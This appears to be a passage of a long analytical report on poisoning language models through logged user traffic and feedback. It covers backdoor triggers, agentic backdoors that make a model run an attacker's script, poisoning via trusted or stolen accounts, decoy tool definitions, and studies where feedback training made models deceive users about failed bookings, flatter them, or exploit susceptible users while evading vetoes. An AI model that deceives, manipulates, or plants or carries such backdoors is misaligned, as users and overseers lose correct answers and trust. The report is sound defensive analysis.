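| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |

Phrases that are rare in conversation worked best. "Please" appears in many unpoisoned prompts whose answers have nothing to do with Tesla, and it barely worked. Rarity doesn't explain everything, since the common word "think" worked quite well, and the two models differed greatly on "What do you think?"

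A small number of honest examples can also weaken an attack if they oppose the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models that they had poisoned with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these brought the attack's success rate below 30%, although the thousands of clean examples in the original dataset hadn't prevented the attack. However, a provider would have to know or guess what the attacker had planted before it could write such examples.

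### When honest data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that honest data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can sometimes pick up a habit from another model's output even when the output doesn't show it. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German. Another trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

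In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the German habit. Ordinary lists without the name settle the question. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which the strength of the effect is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ are illustrative. With 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% if there is no clean data or the clean data is unrelated, and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The term $c/n_p$ limits the effect of clean data when there are few poisoned examples. This is consistent with the experiment, where the attack needed about 500 poisoned lists.

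Once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The effect may also be unusual, because the poison didn't need clean data to work in the earlier poisoning studies that Clarke and colleagues review. But the experiment undermines the assumption that honest traffic can't do harm. Honest questions about `copy_table` would correct a reversed call that the attacker had planted without a trigger. If the attacker had tied the reversed call to a project name, the same questions could teach the model to make the error only when a prompt contains that name.

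### Harder behaviours need more poison

Gibberish output is about the easiest behavior to plant in a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result with 250 documents doesn't show that an attacker could make a frontier model follow a complex policy for stealing data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a string of ten unusual characters triggers the model to download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned the initial training of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, one 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 20% of the test prompts. That share was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned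 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between the last two is probably noise. The backdoor rarely worked with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, but even that might be enough for an attacker who could reach thousands of machines.

The form of the poisoned documents also affected the success rate. Hu and colleagues tried a second trigger, file paths containing the word "anthropic", at the same 0.1% share. Documents that explained the rule in ordinary prose gave a success rate of 92.7% over three runs, while imitation transcripts of an agent obeying it gave 3.2%. With prose documents, the corresponding rate for the unusual characters was 10.5%, so a strange-looking trigger isn't always more effective. The path was part of the user's request, whereas the characters were in text attached to an unrelated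 task, which may have made them easier to ignore.

Implanting a false belief that needs no trigger probably also takes a lot of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 million poisoned tokens for 100 comparisons, such as whether California is larger than Texas, or up to about a million tokens per comparison. The poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean ones did, but the test only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. Hillel and colleagues found that this kind of test can greatly overstate the effect on what a model writes on its own.

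Fu and colleagues found it harder to reduce models' general truthfulness than their helpfulness. With 5% of the preference data poisoned, the trigger lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score by 48% and its truthfulness score by 15%. These scores don't measure how hard it is to plant one specific falsehood, which may need far less influence over the model.

Other fine-tuning work still finds that a small number of poisoned examples is enough for a simple backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used prompt length as the trigger, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. This supports the low counts from GPT-3.5, but doesn't by itself show that the number needed stays the same as honest data grows.

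### From a training set to a provider's logs

The fine-tuning results apply most directly to a provider that trains its model to imitate logged responses. If an attacker can get the model to write the response they want after a rare trigger, and the provider keeps the records, fifty to a few hundred such records may be enough. But Souly and colleagues wrote both sides of each poisoned example and placed it in the dataset themselves, whereas a user first has to steer the model into giving the response.

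The provider's sampling also changes the calculation. The experiments count examples in the training set, whereas an attacker can only choose how many to submit. Suppose a provider picks $T$ records at random from $N$ in its logs. To get 250 poisoned records into the training set, the attacker must on average submit

$$250 \times \frac{N}{T}.$$

If $T$ is fixed, this number grows in proportion to the traffic, so the attacker again needs a fixed share of all requests. If Tencent had drawn CodeBuddy's 50,000 training samples at random from one day's 2.7 million requests, an attacker would have needed about 13,500 poisoned requests to place 250 of them. Tencent's actual selection wasn't random, and an attacker who knew which requests were likely to be selected could need fewer. A provider that trains on nearly everything it logs loses this protection, because nearly every poisoned request enters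 the training data.

The effect of poisoned examples also depends on when they arrive. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. Cursor retrains Composer so often that the effect might fade if an attacker poisoned one cycle and stopped, but a patient attacker could keep submitting examples. Cursor also uses large batches, so 250 poisoned records that arrived in the same few updates might teach the model less than the same number spread over many cycles. Nobody in these studies tested a model that keeps learning from its own users.

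There is much less evidence on the number and share of false votes an attack needs. In PoisonBench the attacker could rewrite the preferred response, which an ordinary user cannot do. According to Clarke and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr failed to plant a universal backdoor through a reward model when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, so a small, constant number of poisoned examples may not be enough there. Hillel and colleagues' comparison of different amounts of ordinary feedback is too unreliable to settle the question. A better test would hold the number of false votes fixed and add honest votes, first on unrelated subjects and then on the one under attack. None of these experiments covers rewards that a provider computes from deleted code or follow-up messages, and the same test would be useful for those.

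## Whether a trusted account is a reliable source

A few hundred poisoned records may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, so a provider that trains on logs has good reason to be selective. It could use only records from accounts it trusts, such as those of its own staff, long-standing customers or companies under contract. This would make attacks harder, because an attacker could no longer submit poisoned text through a new free account. But the provider vets only the account holder, and much of the text in a trusted account may come from someone else.

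### What a provider gains by knowing its customers

A company with a contract has more to lose than someone with a free account, who can often replace a lost account the same day. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its Claude models or build products on them. A customer must help Anthropic verify its identity and how it uses the service, and it is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service, or that the customer or any of its end users is breaking the usage rules. The customer must also defend Anthropic against claims that third parties bring over the customer's inputs.

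These powers probably work best as a deterrent. A software company that tried to teach Claude the reversed `copy_table` call would risk losing a model its own products depend on, and would risk its reputation if the story came out. The financial penalty might be small, because the terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, apart from the duty to cover third-party claims. Under that limit, a customer paying $500 a month would owe at most $6,000. A court might refuse to apply the limit to deliberate sabotage, but Anthropic would first have to notice the poisoning and trace it to the customer.

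Payment history is a rougher sign of commitment. New accounts for Google's Gemini API start on a free tier. To reach the highest of the three paid tiers, a customer must have paid $1,000 in total and made the first payment at least 30 days earlier. Google uses these tiers to set usage limits, not to select training data. But if a provider accepted records only from accounts that met the top tier's requirements, an attacker who wanted ten such accounts would have to spend $10,000 and wait a month. That would deter most people who attacked Tay for fun, but not a well-funded competitor.

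A provider knows its own staff best, and can ask them what an odd record meant, which it can rarely do with a stranger. GitHub planned to use data from its own employees as well as from staff at Microsoft, its parent company. But staff use a product in fewer ways than the public does. GitHub gave this as a reason for also using data from outside users, which it expected to improve its models for a more diverse range of uses.

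### What the current terms allow

Providers' data terms treat some accounts differently. The table shows the defaults in OpenAI's developer guide, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub's updated terms, Anthropic's commercial terms, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

| Service | Traffic the provider may train on by default | Traffic it leaves out by default | Date |
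|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal ChatGPT conversations, unless the user opts out | API, ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise | API excluded since 1 March 2023 |
| Gemini API | Unpaid use | Paid use, and all use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | Terms effective 23 March 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise plans | Since 24 April 2026 |
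| Claude | Free, Pro and Max plans, unless the user opts out | API, Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education | Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 |

OpenAI keeps logs of most API traffic, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. An organisation can also choose to share its traffic for other purposes. Some that do get free tokens, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. They get up to 1 million a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts in the lower usage tiers. Enterprise customers and customers for whom OpenAI has agreed to retain no data can't share their inputs and outputs in this way.

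An attacker could use this offer to send poisoned exchanges for free, though they would need an organisation that qualified and had a positive balance. If each exchange takes 500 tokens, 250 exchanges would use 125,000 tokens, half of the smallest daily allowance. The poisoned exchanges might still have no effect, because OpenAI uses shared data to study usage and measure quality as well as to inform training, and doesn't promise that any particular record will reach a training set.

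Google treats API use as paid only if it goes through a project with an active billing account. Linking a billing account therefore makes a developer easier to identify, but also removes their future traffic from the data Google uses to improve its products. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, part of a site that tracks such documents, shows the same effective date in a copy captured on 21 October 2026, so these terms were still current then.

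GitHub also leaves out data from enterprise-owned repositories. According to heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026), GitHub exempts students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free. Opting out stops collection only from that point on.

The rules for Claude have the most exceptions. Anthropic presented its 2025 switch to an opt-out model as giving consumers a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that Anthropic had previously trained only on data from users who had switched the setting on. Even if users opt out, Anthropic can train on material they give feedback on and material it flags for safety review, according to a clause of the consumer terms that ConductAtlas quotes.

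Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on customers' content. But its *Service Specific Terms*, which take precedence if the two conflict, allow it for customers who join the Development Partner Program. Members share their sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the company. *Is my data used for model training?* describes another exception for business customers. If an employee clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it. An organisation's owner can turn these buttons off.

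### Why the best-known customers are often missing

By default, providers often exclude the customers they can identify best from training and include those they know least. This is an inference from the terms, and none of the four companies has announced it as a policy. Google has billing details for the developers whose traffic it excludes, and GitHub has data protection agreements with the organisations it excludes. Free users may have given neither company payment details. There are exceptions, since people who pay for Copilot Pro+ or Claude Max are included unless they opt out, and the Development Partner Program includes whole companies.

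The companies give privacy and contractual duties as their reasons. Google warns users of its unpaid services not to submit confidential or personal information, and Anthropic's commercial terms classify a customer's content as confidential. The European exception shows especially clearly that Google isn't sorting accounts by reliability. A developer in Paris and one in New York can be equally honest and use the same free quota, but Google may use only the New York developer's traffic to improve its models.

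Some customers also keep identifiable programmers' work out of the training data. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) approves Copilot for university code only through the business and enterprise licences that the university manages. Staff may use a personal plan for such code only if they turn training off and get written approval first. GitHub could easily identify these programmers through their employer, but the university withholds their work to protect it.

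The companies may screen the records they collect for poisoning without describing the process in their data terms, which are written to tell customers what will happen to their text. But the defaults in those terms are not a list of sources that the provider has judged trustworthy.

### An identity check does not test what someone writes

Under changes that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity to help keep its services secure (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*, 2026). Such a check can make it harder for one person to run dozens of accounts, but it can't establish whether that person knows the order of the arguments in `copy_table`. Under the commercial terms, customers guarantee that they have the right to submit their inputs, but not that the inputs are accurate.

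Some of the most trustworthy users send false statements as part of their work. A tester checking whether a model will correct a mistaken user might write, "Since `copy_table` takes the target first, how do I back up `orders`?" The premise is deliberately false. If the model accepts it and writes the reversed call, the tester has found a fault, but the log now contains a false statement and an answer that agrees with it. The tester might also thank the model to see whether it will correct itself later.

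Several of the programmes that supply training data attract this kind of traffic:

- In early 2025, Google's *Pricing models* described the free tier of the Gemini API as being "for testing purposes". Google may use traffic from that tier to improve its models.
- OpenAI runs up to seven evaluations a week at no charge for organisations that share them. An evaluation is a set of test prompts with a way of grading the answers, and a good one may well include false premises.
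- The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives joining its Trusted Tester Program as an example of opting in to training.

None of these companies has said that it imitates the answers given in tests, and there are safe ways to use the tests. If the tester supplies the correct answer and the provider trains on that, the false premise becomes a useful exercise. The same is true of conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review, which it says it uses partly to get better at detecting harmful content. A classifier can learn to recognise an attack from an exchange labelled as one, but a chat model trained to imitate that exchange learns to go along with the attack. The provider therefore needs to know what the user was trying to do, which it can't infer from the account's good standing.

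Honest customers with trusted accounts can also fill a log with useless records without knowing it. In Claude Code source code that leaked in March 2026, the blogger alex000kim found a developer's comment about a fault in the step that shortens long conversations. This step had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in the worst one. The failures wasted about 250,000 API calls a day. There is no sign that any of these calls entered a training set.

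### Other people's text in a trusted account

A contract with an online shop binds the shop, not the people who type into its chatbot. Anthropic's commercial terms count text from a customer's end users as part of the customer's inputs. The shop's name, address and payment history give the provider no information about these people. If a fraction $q$ of them is malicious and there are $N$ of them, the chance that the account carries at least one malicious user is

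$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a shop with 50,000 shoppers has about a 99% chance of having at least one malicious shopper. The expected number is only five, so this doesn't mean that most of the shop's data is bad. But one malicious shopper could submit enough records to plant a backdoor if the provider trained on all of those records.

Anthropic doesn't train on a shop's chatbot traffic by default, but some other arrangements allow such training. Google requires developers to use its paid service for applications offered to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Elsewhere, a small shop can run its chatbot on the unpaid quota, and the shoppers' messages then fall under the terms for unpaid use. An organisation that shares its API traffic with OpenAI shares everything sent through the projects it selects. It confirms that it has permission to share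 the data, but it may not know whether its customers' statements are true. OpenAI avoided this problem with InstructGPT by leaving out traffic from customers' finished products, though its reason was consent.

A single company can also have many users. When an organisation joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program, its enrolment applies to all its members, according to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. One administrator can therefore add the sessions of thousands of employees, contractors and trainees to the data available for training. Anthropic tells members that their organisation has enrolled. This is good for privacy, but it would also let a disgruntled employee know that their sessions might be used to train the next model.

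Agents bring in text from people who have no connection with the account. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the program has more than 40 tools for tasks such as reading files, running commands and fetching information. What these tools return becomes part of the model's input. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to add a backup feature, and the agent reads an online guide that gives the arguments of `copy_table` in the wrong order. The agent follows the guide, and the programmer, who doesn't know the library, accepts the code. The record then contains the false instruction, the wrong code and the programmer's acceptance of it, although everyone with access to the account acted in good faith.

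The person who wrote the guide may have intended this. Poisoned web pages can reach a model through scraping, but they can also enter a log when an agent reads them during a trusted customer's session. The attacker can't choose which sessions include the page, and many agents would have to read it before the number of records approached the few hundred used in the fine-tuning experiments. A guide to an obscure library could still slowly reach that number, because there might be few other pages for agents to read.

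Anthropic partly blocks this route. Its consumer training data excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the conversation. It does include data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. A false statement in a connected document could also enter the data if Claude repeats it in an answer. GitHub similarly excludes code that it only stores, but may use the parts that Copilot processes while an individual user is working. A false comment in somebody else's project can therefore become training data when a trusted user opens the file.

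### Stolen keys and resold access

Software usually identifies itself to an API with a key, a long string that it sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as the account holder. Anthropic requires business customers to report promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account, and bans them from reselling the service without its approval. These clauses show that Anthropic expects some accounts to be stolen or resold. They don't show how often this happens, or whether anyone has used such an account to poison a model.

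A thief would find a trusted account especially useful if the provider trained only on such accounts. Suppose the provider's full logs contain 1,000 honest records with the correct `copy_table` call, and a thief adds 50 with the reversed one. On the simple assumption from the previous section that a model's answers match the proportions in its data, the reversed call would come up in

$$\frac{50}{50+1{,}000} \approx 5\%$$

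of answers. If the provider keeps only trusted accounts, and they supply 20 of the honest records, the same 50 poisoned ones would bring the figure to 71%. Restricting the data to trusted accounts reduces the number of people who can attack, but also removes most of the honest users who would have outweighed a successful attacker.

Resale is a different problem because the account holder knows about it. The provider sees one customer with a good payment record, but the requests may come from hundreds of people, and only the reseller might be able to identify them. A reseller that trains on its own records has the same problem, since its customers may have end users of their own.

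Even which software sent a request can be uncertain. According to alex000kim, third-party tools had been using Claude Code's internal interfaces to reach Opus, one of Anthropic's models, at subscription prices instead of the higher per-token price. About ten days before the leak, Anthropic sent legal threats to the makers of one such tool, OpenCode, and they removed its built-in Claude login. The users of these tools had their own subscriptions rather than stolen ones, but some of the traffic from those subscriptions didn't come from Claude Code.

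The leaked code contained a check that a request came from the official program. Before the request is sent, a part of the program that is difficult to modify computes a short code from it, which the server can verify. The blog post lists several ways the check could be disabled or might not apply. Even a perfect check would not detect a thief who logged in to someone else's account through the official program, because it would only show which program sent the request.

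### Records that outlast the trust

When a provider stops trusting a customer, it can suspend the account at once, but the old records remain. Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow training on it, and for 30 days if they don't. It keeps feedback for up to five years. An organisation can leave the Development Partner Program at any time, but Anthropic may store what it has already shared for up to two years. During that time, the organisation could change owners, or discover that someone had stolen its API key long before.

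Deleting the records later may not help. Anthropic promises that a conversation the user deletes won't go into future training, but a model already trained on that conversation keeps whatever it learned. The provider would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or train the model further to correct the error. It would also have to know which records to delete, and privacy protection makes them harder to identify.

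Anthropic removes user and customer IDs from feedback before using it, and doesn't link a development partner's training data to other customer information. Google disconnects unpaid API traffic from the Google account, API key and project before human reviewers see it. GitHub removes identifying details or combines data from different users when possible. A reviewer who finds one strange exchange about `copy_table` may therefore be unable to tell whether the same account sent 200 more. If a customer reports a stolen key, the people who maintain the training data may not be able to find the thief's records.

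Removing identifiers protects users from having their conversations traced back to them, and it would be wrong to stop doing it just to make poisoning easier to investigate. A provider could check accounts before it removes the identifiers, or replace each identifier with a code that only a security team can reverse. The companies' published terms don't describe either practice. Without some such step, the people training a model can't tell whether a record came from a trusted account, or find the records from an account that later proves untrustworthy. Scoring users by their past reliability also requires a link between each record and its source.

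### The decoy tools in Claude Code

A reputable company may have its own reasons for putting false material into somebody else's logs. Many readers thought they had found an example in the code of Claude Code. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of the program with a file meant for internal debugging. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files, which other people copied within hours. Anthropic said the leak came from a packaging mistake and exposed no sensitive customer data.

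The code dealt in part with distillation, training one model on the output of another. A company could record what Claude Code sends and receives and train a competing agent on the recordings, which would make the company a provider in the sense used here. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using the service to train competing models.

According to alex000kim's account of the code, the client could add a field called `anti_distillation`, with the value `fake_tools`, to its requests. It did so only if four conditions held:

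1. Anthropic had built the program with this feature included.
2. The user had started Claude Code from the command line.
3. The request was going to Anthropic's own API, not to another company's cloud service.
4. A setting that Anthropic controlled remotely was switched on.

Agents learn what they can do, such as read a file or run a command, from short descriptions called tool definitions. The name `fake_tools` suggests decoy definitions, and the blog post says the field instructs the server to insert them into the prompt. If so, anyone who trained a model on recorded traffic would teach it about tools that don't exist. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* states as fact that the goal is to poison competitors' training data. The security company Trend Micro also describes the feature as a protective mechanism that inserts fake tool definitions.

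The purpose is a reasonable guess from the names. But the leaked code came from the client, and any insertion would have happened on Anthropic's servers. The code shows that the client could request decoys, not what the server did in response, what the decoys looked like, or how many users had the remote setting switched on.

It is also unclear how the decoys would get into a recording. Someone recording on the user's side would capture the request the client sent and the response it received. That copy would not include tool definitions the server added in between, unless the model mentioned a decoy or tried to use one. If the model tried to use one, the client would not have that tool, and a paying customer would see an error. The server may have done something subtler than the feature's name suggests, or the feature may have had little effect on recorded data.

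The blog post describes a second feature, applied only to Anthropic's own staff, that replaced some of the text between the model's tool calls with summaries. This would give anyone recording the exchanges less to learn from without adding anything false. The author thought a determined competitor could get around both features after about an hour of reading the code. For example, a program between the client and the server could remove the field from each request, so the server would have no instruction to add decoys. The author thought Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

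None of these interpretations is based on a measured effect, so a provider can't learn from the leak how much damage decoys do. Measuring that damage would require recording the same coding tasks with and without the field, training a copy of one model on each set, and counting how often each copy called tools that didn't exist.

If the commentators are right about the purpose, though, Anthropic was willing to give misleading data to anyone copying its model while serving its paying customers normally. A company training on recorded Claude sessions would have had good reason to consider Anthropic a competent and well-known source, and might have checked Claude's responses less carefully than text from strangers. Anthropic's reputation depends on how well Claude works for its customers, and would suffer little if a competitor's unauthorised copy turned out badly.

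## What honest feedback teaches a model

Most people who use a language model are honest and want good answers from it, but they can still supply wrong training data. Some don't know the right answer, some reward an answer because it pleases them, and some do things that the provider misinterprets.

The programmer who believes that `copy_table` takes the target first votes down the correct call in good faith, out of ignorance. Another user might ask whether her backup plan is sound, get a warm but careless yes, and upvote it because she hoped to hear it. A colleague might accept forty lines of clumsy code because they run and rewriting them would take all afternoon. A provider that counts kept code as a success, as Cursor and GitHub do, will treat those lines as good code, although the colleague never thought they were.

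### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear even when that is false or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

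OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

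A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the total reward for an answer is

$$R = aP + bU,$$

where $P$ is the score from the primary signal, $U$ is the score based on users' votes, and $a$ and $b$ are their weights. A candid answer has $P = 0.9$ and $U = 0.5$, and a flattering one has $P = 0.7$ and $U = 0.8$. The flattering answer wins when $0.3b > 0.2a$, that is, when $b$ is more than two thirds of $a$. A modest increase in $b$ may leave the candid answer ahead, and so may a modest decrease in $a$, while the two together put the flattering answer in front. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

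OpenAI's two accounts differ on the role of the votes. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents them as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the update's problems to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later one describes the reward signal based on votes as new. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used votes in some other way. The votes probably contributed to the problems, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because neither account compares versions trained with and without the new signal.

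Several tests failed to stop the release. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that users would approve of, so the model was likely to do well on a test of approval.

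The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when it uses feedback.

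It is uncertain whether long-term satisfaction is a safer target. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a response a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of real reactions, which were also associated with users staying longer. But its developers warn that the reward model mainly captures positive tone, and they use it only alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. A signal that accurately predicts whether people will like a model and keep using it can therefore still be a poor guide to whether the model is right.

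### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't isolate the effect of training for approval from that episode. Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closer to isolating it a year earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on ratings from other language models playing users. They built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

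| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapy chatbot | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky | A conversation after which they did it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
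| Asking a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The training repeated the same cycle:

1. The current model talked to simulated users.
2. The model playing the user rated the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers took the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that this model gave to each.
3. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
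4. They trained the model on these votes with KTO, and began again with the new version.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, and KTO can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2, a family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

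In the booking conversations, users could not see the booking system's error message, so a false confirmation looked like good service. Even a perfectly fair person would have rated it well. In the therapy conversations, by contrast, users had all the relevant information and rewarded encouragement because they wanted it.

The set-up was artificial. The booking system always failed, people who took the risky action always had a good time, and no real person rated anything. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not that it is common.

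### How a few susceptible users can be enough

Many real people would rate a therapy chatbot badly for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed two groups of users. Susceptible users, whose background notes described them as, for example, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in that group, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

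This result is surprising if one expects the majority to outvote the minority. Let $q$ be the share of susceptible users, $g$ the reward that a harmful answer gains with each of them, and $l$ the reward that it loses with everybody else. If the model has to answer everyone in the same way, harmful answers pay only when

$$qg > (1-q)\,l.$$

With equal gains and losses, susceptible users would have to be a majority for harmful answers to increase average reward. But if the model can tell the groups apart, it can give each group the answers it rewards. Harmful answers to susceptible users then increase reward whenever $g$ is positive, whatever the value of $q$, provided there are enough examples to learn from. The other users never see these answers, so they can't vote them down. Williams and colleagues compare the outcome to a backdoor that no attacker planted, with the user's character as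 the trigger.

Even an arbitrary cue was enough for the model to target susceptible users. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to exploit the susceptible users even faster. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to work out the user's group from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully towards 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others. Memory may give a deployed chatbot similar cues. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

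The researchers' method of choosing votes may have given the susceptible 2% of users more influence than they would have elsewhere. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs up. If the ranking covered all users together and every susceptible user's conversation reached that top group, those users would have supplied about a third of the positive examples. They would have less influence if a provider trained on a random sample of ratings, although the people who choose to rate conversations are not a random sample of users.

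Standard tests would not have revealed the problems with the trained models. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same even when all users were susceptible, and they did not differ from the original model's scores when only 2% of users were.

### When another rater could veto the votes

An obvious remedy is to let someone other than the user veto bad ratings. An outsider reading a conversation in which a chatbot encourages gambling can see that the user's thumbs up is undeserved. The abstract of *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, a workshop version of the same research, describes the vetoes as coming from external annotators, but in the experiments by Williams and colleagues the annotator was another language model, GPT-4o-mini.

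There were four versions of the veto. In the first three, GPT-4o-mini answered a general question about whether the response was harmful, applied a list of written principles, or scored the harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. These three versions removed vetoed conversations from the training data, and the fourth used them as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere.

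In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini vetoed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. It learned instead to raise doubts about the plan, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Users who dropped the plan never found out about the error, and the conversation looked harmless enough to escape a veto. The researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding an error was deception, but this didn't help much.

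The vetoes had therefore replaced a lie that the customer would discover at the airport with a nudge that might never be discovered. A stronger model or a careful person might have recognised the nudge, but the experiment doesn't test either. Any such rater would still need to spot what the user missed, which is hardest for the subtle behaviour that training favours once the obvious kind is no longer rewarded.

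### What real conversations add

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs up more often than the baseline.

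The timing of the vote may partly explain this. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it. If they had voted when they received the draft, their vote would have reflected their relief rather than their later regret. Other users acted on conspiracy theories Claude had supported, and most showed no regret, so even a later vote might have been positive. The data can't establish that people voted for these answers because they were harmful, since people who bring personal troubles to a chatbot may vote more generously. But it does suggest that the simulated users in the 2024 experiment had some basis in real behavior.

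The meaning of praise also depends on where the conversations were collected. Liu and colleagues compared two public collections. In LMSYS, where people came mainly to test models, the prompts that led to praise were of the lowest quality. Many came from users who were trying to get round a model's safety training and praised it when they succeeded. In WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, praise tended to follow the best prompts. A provider that trained on every praised response would therefore reward good work in WildChat but also responses that broke safety rules in LMSYS.

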